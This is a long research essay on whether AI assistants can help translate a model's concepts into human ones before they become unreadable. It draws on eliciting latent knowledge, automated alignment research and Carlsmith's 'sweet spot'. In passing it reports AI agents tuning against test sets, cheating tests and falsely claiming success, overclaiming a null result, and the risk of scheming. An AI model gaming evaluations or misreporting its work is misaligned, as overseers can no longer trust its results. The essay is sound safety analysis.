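# Whether there will be a period in which AI can help translate its concepts into ours

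## The deferral plan and the period it depends on

A machine learning model that predicts some part of the world has to represent it internally, but it may not use the same categories people do. A mind's or model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. Concept translation means finding what in a model's ontology corresponds to a human concept, and where the correspondence fails. Overseeing an AI system requires this, because people ask questions in human concepts ("Is the money still in the account?", "Was anyone hurt?"), while the information that would answer them is stored in the model in another form.

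Nobody has a reliable method for concept translation. One proposal is to leave most of the work to AI systems that can do research. That requires a period in which these systems can make progress on the problem while humans can still read the systems' concepts. If the period never comes, or passes in a few weeks, the proposal fails.

### The diamond and the camera

The best-known illustration of the problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC looks for training methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes. The example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, with a diamond inside. No human can work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI does it. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate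 sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record if the vault carries them out. A search procedure tries many sequences, humans rate the predicted footage, and the system executes whichever sequence leads to predicted footage they like.

This procedure selects for footage that looks good, so it could choose an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predictor could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state, but the humans have no access to that information. The humans could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues think this may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the prospect of people continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security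 system.

The natural remedy is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where humans are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard cases.

To show how this can go wrong, the paper supposes that the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depends on which, that assigns probabilities to all of them given some observations. In this setup, two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

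A direct translator maps the values the predictor has inferred for its own variables onto the human's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z), while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred and works out what a human who saw the predicted footage and the actions would conclude.

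Let z be the predictor's inferred state, v the footage and a the actions. The direct translator computes some function f(z), and the human simulator computes h(v, a). On the training examples humans are confident and, one hopes, right, so f(z) = h(v, a), and no training score can distinguish the two. They give different answers when the footage is misleading, where f(z) is "gone" and h(v, a) is "safe", but nobody has reliable labels for those cases. Mislabelled training examples favour the human simulator, because h reproduces the person's mistake, f does not, and training rewards matching the label.

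The problem of reliably finding the right correspondence between an AI's concepts and ours is known as ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues use the term for the case where the AI does inference in a probabilistic model that matches the human one in some way, and the main difficulty is working out how. They tried two kinds of fix and found counterexamples to both.

One approach was to use better data. A human operator could stage a trick in the vault and label the footage with what he did, so that a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would get it wrong. But a reporter that makes the best possible inference within human concepts would get it right and still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

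The other fix was to penalise the bad reporter for its structure. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans reason, while a direct translator only needs definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity favours the translator while the predictor is small. But the translator grows with the predictor's ontology, with no obvious upper bound, while the simulator stays the same size. Once the predictor is large enough, the penalty favours the simulator instead. A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, although the authors found it more promising because a translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

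The authors find it useful to picture the mismatch as one between a human who thinks in solid objects and a model that represents atoms, but they think this case is unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the model's internal structure is neither a finer nor a coarser version of human concepts and may not have a short description. However, they want only correct answers to questions that are already meaningful to humans and whose answers would be plain to anyone who understood the situation, which is less than a full account of the model's ontology.

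One of their examples shows the limits of even this modest kind of translation. Suppose an AI represents flu as the work of viruses, and its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the overseers use the word to describe. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should not agree, even though the pattern looks the same. Other cases fall in between, where the human concept isn't precise enough to give an answer, and a good translation would mark them as such.

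### Leaving the work to assistants

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues observed that people who expected AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) to work out in practice mostly relied on one of two hopes. Some thought eliciting a model's knowledge would be easy at every level of capability. Others thought it would become hard only for superintelligent systems, and that before then, weaker AIs trained on tasks humans can break into pieces and check would help humanity reach safety, for instance by solving alignment themselves.

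The deferral plan applies the hope placed in weaker AIs to concept translation, leaving most of that work to future AI research assistants. Here, "assistant" means the AI system that does this research, and "target model" means the system whose concepts the assistant is meant to translate. They may be the same system.

OpenAI officially adopted a broad version of the plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy, roughly human-level alignment researcher and using it to do the rest of the work. Leike later moved to Anthropic, and the plan has changed little. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that humans only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust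 to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they can do this because alignment research is their own field, so they will be able to "read and understand" what such a model is doing. He also argues that if humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. He is writing about alignment research as a whole, so handing it over would include handing over concept translation.

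The plan is appealing mainly because it could supply a lot of labour for safety research. In an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith (2025) points out that AI developers will increasingly use AI labour to make AI more capable. If safety research has to rely on human labour in the meantime, and nobody slows development, the gap between what developers can build and what they can control will widen quickly. On that view, it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it.

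There is some evidence that AI can supply this labour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, in models of about two to seven billion parameters. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, ran them and tried again. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the project paid its researchers $150 an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

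A bigger reservation for concept translation is that a benchmark scored every attempt in that experiment. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly for that reason, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Nobody can write a benchmark that would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator in the cases that matter, because nobody knows the right answers in those cases. The experiment is good evidence that assistants can search cheaply for methods when success is measurable, but it doesn't show how well they would do when it isn't.

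### Why the plan has a deadline

Suppose an assistant studies a target model and reports in English that a certain pattern of internal activity stands for "the diamond is in the room". The assistant computes in its own ontology, so the English sentence may be a translation of what it has inferred about the target, or it may be the sentence a human researcher would find most convincing. The distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator therefore applies to the assistant too.

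If humans can read the assistant's concepts, they have some way to tell what its answer means. If they can't, they have an unclear answer about a model they already couldn't read, and using another assistant to check that answer raises the same question about the new assistant. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that models may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability, and that it would then become "increasingly unclear whether they are using words to directly explain their own beliefs". More recently, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that he and his colleagues at Anthropic have become more concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

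Researchers can check some of the assistant's answers without interpreting the assistant itself. A proof checker can verify a proof it supplies. To test a translation tool it supplies, researchers can build a small model, plant known concepts in it, and see whether the tool recovers them. Leike lists several areas of alignment research where progress can already be measured in ways like these. Such checks work whatever ontology the assistant has, but they are limited by what humans know about the right answer. Whether a tool that works on planted concepts also works on a frontier model is a judgement for which someone has to rely on the assistant's reasoning, so this part of the work must be done while humans can still understand that reasoning.

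ARC had a more general version of this fear, which explains its unusual way of working. Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop a new one. Any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart humans could fail very quickly once systems become superhuman in key domains. Clear warnings might not come until the danger was close, and rapid progress would make all of this worse. They also suspected that a solution would become urgent soon after experiments on the problem became straightforward.

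So they study the worst case. One researcher proposes a training method, and another looks for any coherent situation in which it would fail. A single such situation, however improbable, is enough to reject the method. A method that survived would keep working indefinitely, whereas the deferral plan allows methods that will eventually stop working and depends on finding replacements in time.

How fast methods will expire is in dispute, and neither side has measured it. Leike describes the route to an automated alignment researcher as a series of incremental improvements to existing models, which would let safeguards evolve along with them. In the same essay, he acknowledges that capabilities may improve much faster once AI does more of the AI research, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. Both could be true, but incremental improvement is reassuring only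 if the increments come slowly enough for safeguards to keep up.

The deadline for translating AI concepts may also be less strict than it seems, because humans could eventually trust AIs without reading their concepts. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers handing nearly all safety work to AIs, including open-ended work whose results humans cannot check effectively. The hope is that AIs which start out aligned and wise enough will maintain and improve their own alignment and that of their successors. Humans would then need to read the AIs' concepts only until the handover. But someone would still have to decide whether the first AIs meet that standard. The proposal also mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its overseers. Reading the AI's concepts would be one way to rule it out.

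Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. It expects, though it says it is uncertain, that extra capability starts to make good deference harder not far above that minimum. If something similar is true of concept translation, the useful range of capability is narrow.

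### Defining the window

For now, we treat capability as a single number c. The usefulness threshold U is the lowest capability at which an assistant makes real progress on concept translation. The legibility limit L is the capability at which humans, using the tools available at the time, can no longer read an assistant's concepts. The window is the period in which assistants with U ≤ c < L exist.

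Both thresholds can move. A better tool for reading models raises L, and an assistant inside the window might build that tool. Human preparation can lower U, since an assistant can do more with a well-posed problem and good test cases. Christiano and colleagues argue for doing such work early partly because it puts people in a better position to delegate to AI systems that have uneven abilities and need close oversight. The thresholds also treat capability as a single number. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on Carlsmith's essay, called this an obvious oversimplification that is reasonable in a toy model, provided people remember that it is one. He also doubted that the level of AI capability and the level that developers can handle safely can be treated as independent quantities. The same doubt applies to U and L, because work done above U can move L.

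People who say "the window" will or won't save the plan may mean any of three claims. Let t_U be the date when assistants first pass U, t_L the date when the last useful assistant becomes unreadable, and T the time the work takes with the assistants' help.

- The window exists: U < L.
- It lasts long enough: t_L − t_U ≥ T.
- People use it: those who control the assistants put enough of them to work on concept translation while it is open.

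An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose assistants become useful one March and unreadable the next. If the translation work takes two years, the window exists but is too short. If the work takes six months but every capable assistant spends the year writing product code, the window is long enough but nobody uses it. Evidence about one claim seldom applies to the others. The experiment by Chen and colleagues bears only loosely on U, while the concern Lindsey describes bears on t_L.

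T depends on what counts as finishing "the work". Assistants might find a method of translation that works at any level of capability, which was ARC's goal. Or they might find one that makes only the next generation of models readable, which would raise L before those models take over the research. The second task is quicker, but someone has to repeat it for every generation.

### A readable assistant and an unreadable target

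Suppose a company keeps an older model whose concepts its researchers can read, and uses it to study a new model whose concepts nobody can read. The new model has passed L. Does that mean the period in which AI can help translate its concepts into ours has ended?

The deferral plan needs a readable assistant, not a readable target, so the window does not close just because the target is unreadable. Humans would hardly need an assistant to study a target they could read unaided. The thresholds L and U therefore apply only to the assistant. But U can then no longer be one fixed number, because an assistant good enough to study a model of its own generation may be no use on a far more capable one. Let U(m) be the capability an assistant needs to make progress on target model m. The window for m is open as long as some available assistant has a capability c with U(m) ≤ c < L. It closes when U(m)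 reaches L, because every assistant good enough to study the target is then unreadable. How long a readable assistant stays useful after the frontier passes L depends on how steeply U(m) climbs as targets improve.

There is little evidence on that slope. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), a personal blog post, claims that weaker models can interpret larger ones and appeals to the "platonic representation hypothesis", the conjecture that different models converge on similar representations of the world as they improve. If a strong version of this were true, U(m) would barely rise. But this is one person's argument, and agreement among models would not show that they agree with humans. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence here, because its agents were far more capable than the models they worked on. Christiano and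 colleagues argue that training may put knowledge into a model with fewer resources than any research process would need to explain it, which suggests that U(m) would rise steeply.

If the older assistant succeeds, the new model becomes readable and can serve as the assistant for the model after it. Errors also carry forward, because people rely partly on their translation of the second model, even if it is slightly wrong, to judge what that model reports about the third.

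The simple condition U < L applies when the assistant and target belong to the same generation or are the same model. This is also the most demanding case, because whatever makes the target hard to read makes the assistant hard to read too. Companies may end up in it by default, because it takes some discipline to keep doing research with an inferior model when a better one is available.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

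Carlsmith describes a closely related window, the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", in which AIs can help a great deal but don't have the option to take over. It begins when frontier AIs become capable enough to radically improve what he calls the security factors: the ability to develop new AI capabilities safely, to track the risks of doing so, and to hold development back when necessary. It ends when AIs become able to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures people have taken.

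He lists three ways the sweet spot could fail to help. It may not exist, because any AI capable enough to be of radical help could already disempower humanity. It may be so narrow that, at the speed AI is progressing, developers pass through it before they can do much. Or it may last a meaningful time, but people may fail to elicit the AIs' capabilities for safety work. He finds it unclear whether anyone will benefit from a sweet spot, and he especially doubts that it would last long.

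A missing sweet spot corresponds to U ≥ L, and one that developers pass through too quickly corresponds to a window shorter than T. A window can also go unused because elicitation fails, or for other reasons, some of which Carlsmith raises separately. Companies might not invest enough in the work, or might not be able to tell that they are in the zone. Elicitation deserves particular attention in concept translation because people have to recognise good work to draw it out of an assistant, and recognising a good translation is itself the unsolved problem.

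The lower edges differ mostly in scope. Carlsmith's covers everything from cybersecurity to negotiation, whereas U concerns a single hard research problem. Carlsmith notes that different security factors may have different sweet spots, so AIs might help greatly with coordination well before they can do alignment research.

The sweet spot ends when AI becomes dangerous, and the window closes when people can no longer understand its concepts. Either can happen first. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, which makes excellent predictions that no human can explain. Such a model would have no way to gain power. A more general assistant whose concepts nobody can understand might also be harmless for a while, if its developers confine it and monitor it well. In both cases, the window has closed but the sweet spot remains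 open. The confined assistant could still write code and run experiments that people check by their results, but people could not rely much on its explanations of what a concept means.

Conversely, an AI might be able to disempower humanity while its concepts remain readable. Carlsmith calls the territory past his upper edge the "spicy zone", where humans depend on the AIs choosing not to use their power. The window would still be open in this case, which would be valuable because people who can read a system's concepts have a way to check the motives they are depending on.

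Countermeasures also affect the two edges differently. Tighter security and better defences against cyberattack push back the point at which an AI could take over, but they don't make its concepts easier to read. A better method for reading models raises L directly and probably also widens the sweet spot, since overseers who understand what a system is planning can block more of its options.

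## What an assistant must be able to do to help

Research on concept translation consists of several jobs, and an assistant could be excellent at some and useless at others. It has to find candidate representations in the target model, propose which of them correspond to the human concept, test the proposal by intervening on the model, state where the correspondence fails, and decide cases where the human concept gives no clear answer. Developers find it much easier to automate work they can check, so it matters whether success at each job can be checked by experiment, by proof, or only by someone's judgement.

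### Consent, step by step

A hospital might have an AI system that talks patients through their treatment options and books their operations. It does this well because it predicts what each patient will do, such as turning up, cancelling or asking for a second opinion. The hospital wants to know whether each patient consented. Nobody trained the system to answer that, and a signed form doesn't settle it, since people sign forms they haven't understood. To help, an assistant would have to find out what in the system, if anything, corresponds to consent.

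The assistant starts by looking for internal activity that might carry information about consent. It collects conversations in which doctors agree that the patient plainly consented, and others in which they agree that the patient plainly didn't. It runs these through the system and records the activity at each layer as a long list of numbers, h. Then it fits a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum w·h and classifies a conversation as consent when the sum is above some threshold. If the probe also classifies new conversations correctly, something in h tracks consent or something closely associated with it, which could be as shallow as the words "yes, go ahead".

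Suppose the search turns up several candidates. One tracks whether the patient has said yes, another how well the patient could restate the risks, and another how likely the patient is to back out if asked again tomorrow. A fourth relates somehow to the course of the conversation, but no human word fits it. The assistant has to propose a rule for which combination of these counts as consent. This rule is the direct translator's function f(z), written out for a single concept. Experiments can show whether a rule agrees with the doctors on clear cases, but many rules will, including one that just predicts what a doctor would conclude from the transcript. Choosing between them takes judgement, unless researchers planted the concept in the model and so know the answer.

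The assistant can narrow the choice by intervening, which means changing an internal quantity directly while leaving the input alone. If a candidate quantity stands for the patient's understanding of the risks, reducing it in the middle of a conversation should make the system explain the risks again and predict more cancellations, but should not change its estimate of the patient's age. The assistant can write these predictions down beforehand, so an experiment can refute the proposal. The experiment will also reveal whether the system computes a pattern but never uses it. But interventions can't distinguish two concepts that have the same effects in every test anyone runs, which might be the case for "the patient understood" and "the patient won't sue".

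Proof has a small role here. For a simple enough model, a researcher might prove that two internal quantities agree on every input in some range, or that one cannot affect the other. But nobody can prove that either quantity is consent, because consent has no formal definition.

The assistant must also be able to say where the correspondence fails. A rule that works for planned operations may fail in emergencies, for patients who agree with everything they hear, or in conversations where the system has steered the patient. Experiments can find such failures one at a time but can't show that none are left, so someone has to judge which untested cases are enough like the tested ones for the rule to hold. Overseers will most want a translation in the strange cases that nobody tested, so it is dangerous to rely on one without stated limits.

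Finally, suppose the system predicts how a patient would respond to forty truthful descriptions of the operation and uses the one most likely to get a yes. The patient understands the risks and would say yes again tomorrow, but would have declined after hearing any one of thirty others. Doctors could know every number inside the system and still disagree about whether this is consent. An assistant can notice that the case is unsettled and work out what each answer would commit the hospital to. A survey can then establish what doctors say, but whether a ruling extends the concept of consent well is purely a matter of judgement.

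### Research that experiments can check, and research they can't

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Empirical alignment research resembles biology or physics, where researchers can test an idea against data, or check the mathematics, before they have to rely on it. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and no answer arrives in time to show who was right. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because people could check it with predictions and mathematics.

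Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating empirical science and a weak one of evaluating conceptual work, where experts keep disagreeing. He classes a study that traced circuits inside a language model and intervened on them to confirm the analysis as empirical, and the original work by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual. By that standard, finding candidates and intervening on them are empirical tasks, and deciding unclear cases is a conceptual one. Proposing a correspondence and stating its limits are mixed, since both begin with experiments and end with a judgement about cases that no experiment covered.

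Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. It means AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Like Leike, he thinks this is a much easier goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. Humans might still have to supervise an alignment MVP, and he uses "hand-off" for the point at which they no longer play a meaningful part. The deferral plan could start with less than an alignment MVP, because an assistant above U only has to make real progress on one problem.

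An alignment MVP has to do conceptual research as well, and Carlsmith worries most about evaluating that part. He proposes automating empirical research first and using much of it to find better ways to evaluate everything else. People usually evaluate work both by examining it and by asking what produced it. A detective believes Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a consistent story, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

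Automated researchers could run many experiments on both kinds of evaluation. For the work itself, they could test scalable oversight, which uses AI to extend what human evaluators can judge, for example by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a person. Carlsmith suggests holding recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them can find them with an AI's help. For consent, they could plant a false translation that agrees with the doctors on every clear case but fails on steered patients.

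To learn about the process, researchers could study how AIs generalise. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result is some evidence about how a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will do at level 3. They could also work on transparency, which includes methods for reading what goes on inside a model. Carlsmith isn't sure how much a huge amount of expert-level interpretability research would help, but thinks it would plausibly help "quite a lot".

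This argument helps less with concept translation than with most alignment problems. For other problems, better tools for reading models are one of several aids to checking conceptual work. In concept translation, the assistant is building those tools, so people can't use the finished versions to verify the assistant. They have to rely on experiments with oversight and on studies of how the assistant generalises. Carlsmith acknowledges that the oversight experiments are harder to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, where few answers are known to be correct, and that a scheming AI could corrupt the evidence about generalisation. Alignment is also, as he notes, a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and concept translation has even fewer of both.

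### Errors that reviewers miss

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, doubt that success at checkable research will carry over so easily. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), they argue that even assistants with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new model is safe.

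They place research tasks on a scale from crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, to fuzzy tasks, which don't. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Saying whether a photo shows a bus is fuzzy too, but people are good at it. Deciding what an experiment on a small test model implies about a powerful one is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and stating where a translation of "consent" stops working is very likely another.

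Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why mistakes by AI would be harder to catch:

- Developers train AIs on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AIs may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so tip off the model under test.
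- Solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow, including arguments in concepts alien to ours.
- AIs that share weights, data and training tend to go wrong together.

The body of the paper adds that AIs can write more than reviewers have time to read carefully.

Training on approval also favoured the human simulator over the direct translator in the vault example. An assistant rewarded when its account of consent persuades doctors will learn what persuades them.

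If ten studies support a translation and each has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a one in ten chance of being false, that chance rises to at least one in ten. Checking a translation with ten copies of the same assistant is closer to the second case, and reviewers may not know what assumption the copies share.

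The paper's evidence that current systems make errors of judgement is mostly about cheating and overclaiming. The paper reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers catch many such errors fairly easily today. The paper predicts that this will get harder as tasks become harder to verify, but no measurements support that prediction yet.

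Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, wants tests in which experts know the right answer and the people using an AI's help do not. They disagree about what we could conclude from a good result. Carlsmith thinks experiments can teach us a great deal about generalisation from work we can check to work we can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure whether a skill has carried over to a task without being able to grade that task. They also point out that scientists usually correct errors by iteration, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead to a dangerous deployment before anyone finds the mistake.

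That last point matters less for translation research than for the decision to deploy. An assistant's wrong account of a laboratory model's concept of consent does little harm, and the next experiment may reveal the error. Iteration helps as long as the research is done well before anyone relies on its results. It does not fix the grading problem, which affects three of the steps: choosing between correspondences that fit the clear cases equally well, stating limits, and deciding unclear cases.

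### What assistants have done so far

The experiment closest to concept translation gave assistants a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from the unreliable labels of a weaker one. A student that copies its teacher learns the mistakes too. A better student uses the labels as a hint about which task the teacher means and then relies on its own knowledge, much as a direct translator would. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered:

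PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

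The 0.97 is probably too high. Agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and Wen and colleagues concede that this let them tune against the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept those that happened to score well. Others worked out the correct label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Results on new datasets are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to an Anthropic summary quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, and even the lower score was double the human baseline. Another leading method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise.

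One of the methods the agents found, which scored 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity for a direction that tracks truth. It does this without labels, by requiring that the verdict flip when the two replies swap places. The search can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method picked the end that agreed more often with the weak teacher. In concept translation, humans are the weak teacher, so such systems can search for candidate representations without labels but still depend on humans to name the patterns they find.

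The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which built on this work, gave agents a wider set of problems. The agents' best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. They also held up on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. This baseline was weaker than those numbers suggest, because on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero once the team had ruled out methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The team also started 30 new runs from human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

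A smaller test in the same study bears on U(m), the capability an assistant needs to work on target m. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. So an assistant can do useful work on a slightly more capable target when an audit measures the results. However, improving a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing what its internal states mean, and the agents in both experiments had a score to improve.

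Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no numerical score to improve. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables normally handles. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

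The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and never returned to them. On personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later named, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

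On that second question, the agent looked inside the model for signals of changed data, found nothing useful in the few it tried, and wrote a paper arguing that the model contained no useful signal. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". An assistant that states the limits of a translation also has to judge where a method stops working, and here an assistant got that badly wrong on a question close to interpretability.

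Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also had no access to Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Still, apart from one lenient tool that had liked early versions, the automated AI reviews never recommended the final drafts, so it is hard to blame the rejections on hostile graders.

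OpenAI's account of its own research supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days for every human working day. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

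AI systems already do some of the work of translation routinely, such as labelling features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside a model. An assistant reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of permission". A second model uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. This makes it easy to find features that might correspond to a concept like consent. But the score measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active. A feature that responds to legal language about consent could get an excellent label and have nothing to do with whether the patient agreed. The label also doesn't show what the model uses the feature for or in which cases the description fails.

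### Which steps current systems have passed

Current systems can do the first step, at least for concepts that people can illustrate with clear examples. They can search a model's activity at scale, and the truth-finding method from Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that they can devise new ways of searching when their attempts are scored.

Agents can also carry out interventions. In the experiment on personas, the agent ran a fair test of a rival way of steering the model and gave up its own main claim when the result overturned it. That is a good sign for the honesty of such tests. But the same agents repeatedly failed to design tests strong enough to settle the question. For now, an assistant can reliably intervene on a target model when a human has decided which intervention would be decisive.

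Assistants can do part of the work of proposing correspondences. They produce many plausible hypotheses, and experts found the early ones reasonable. But no study here shows an assistant choosing the direct translator over a human simulator when both fit the labels, and the weak-to-strong result suggests that it would fall back on the labels to choose. Systems have also not shown that they can state limits, and two different models did badly in the only close test of that skill.

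None of these studies tested whether an assistant can decide cases that the human concept leaves open. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that frontier AIs already seemed better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and that he found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. This is one philosopher's impression, though models have improved a great deal since then. A hospital that asked such a model about the forty descriptions could grade the answer only by thinking about it.

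## What it means for an AI's concepts to be readable, and why they might stop being so

Defining the legibility limit precisely requires defining what it means to "read" a concept. Suppose a model forecasts avalanches, and researchers find an internal quantity that is high on some slopes and low on others. They label it "wind-packed snow", but the label could sound right and still be wrong about many slopes. To test it, they could give an experienced avalanche forecaster the tools available at the time and a fixed number of hours, such as forty. The concept is legible if she can then say what it is and predict how the model will apply it to slopes she hasn't seen.

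To read an AI's concept, a person has to describe it and use the description to predict what the model will do. If the description doesn't help her predict anything, it is only a guess. With enough practice she might learn to anticipate the model by intuition, without a description, but then nobody else could criticise her reading or work out what it implies for an unfamiliar case.

The choice of slopes matters too. If the quantity is low on 95% of them, someone who always answers "low" will be right 95% of the time, so the score should count only improvement over 95%. In its list of the abilities that having a concept involves, *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) distinguishes categorisation, which groups instances together, from discrimination, which separates concepts people might confuse. A good test therefore includes near misses, such as old snow that has melted and refrozen.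 It also includes the rare conditions in which people most need to know what the model means.

Let e(c) be the number of hours a competent person needs, with the tools available at the time, to pass this test on a typical concept of a model with capability c. If the budget is B hours, the legibility limit L is the capability beyond which e(c) stays above B. If e(c) doubles with every generation of models, a budget ten times larger raises L by just over three generations, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. If e(c) instead jumps from days to infinity, a larger budget does not raise L.

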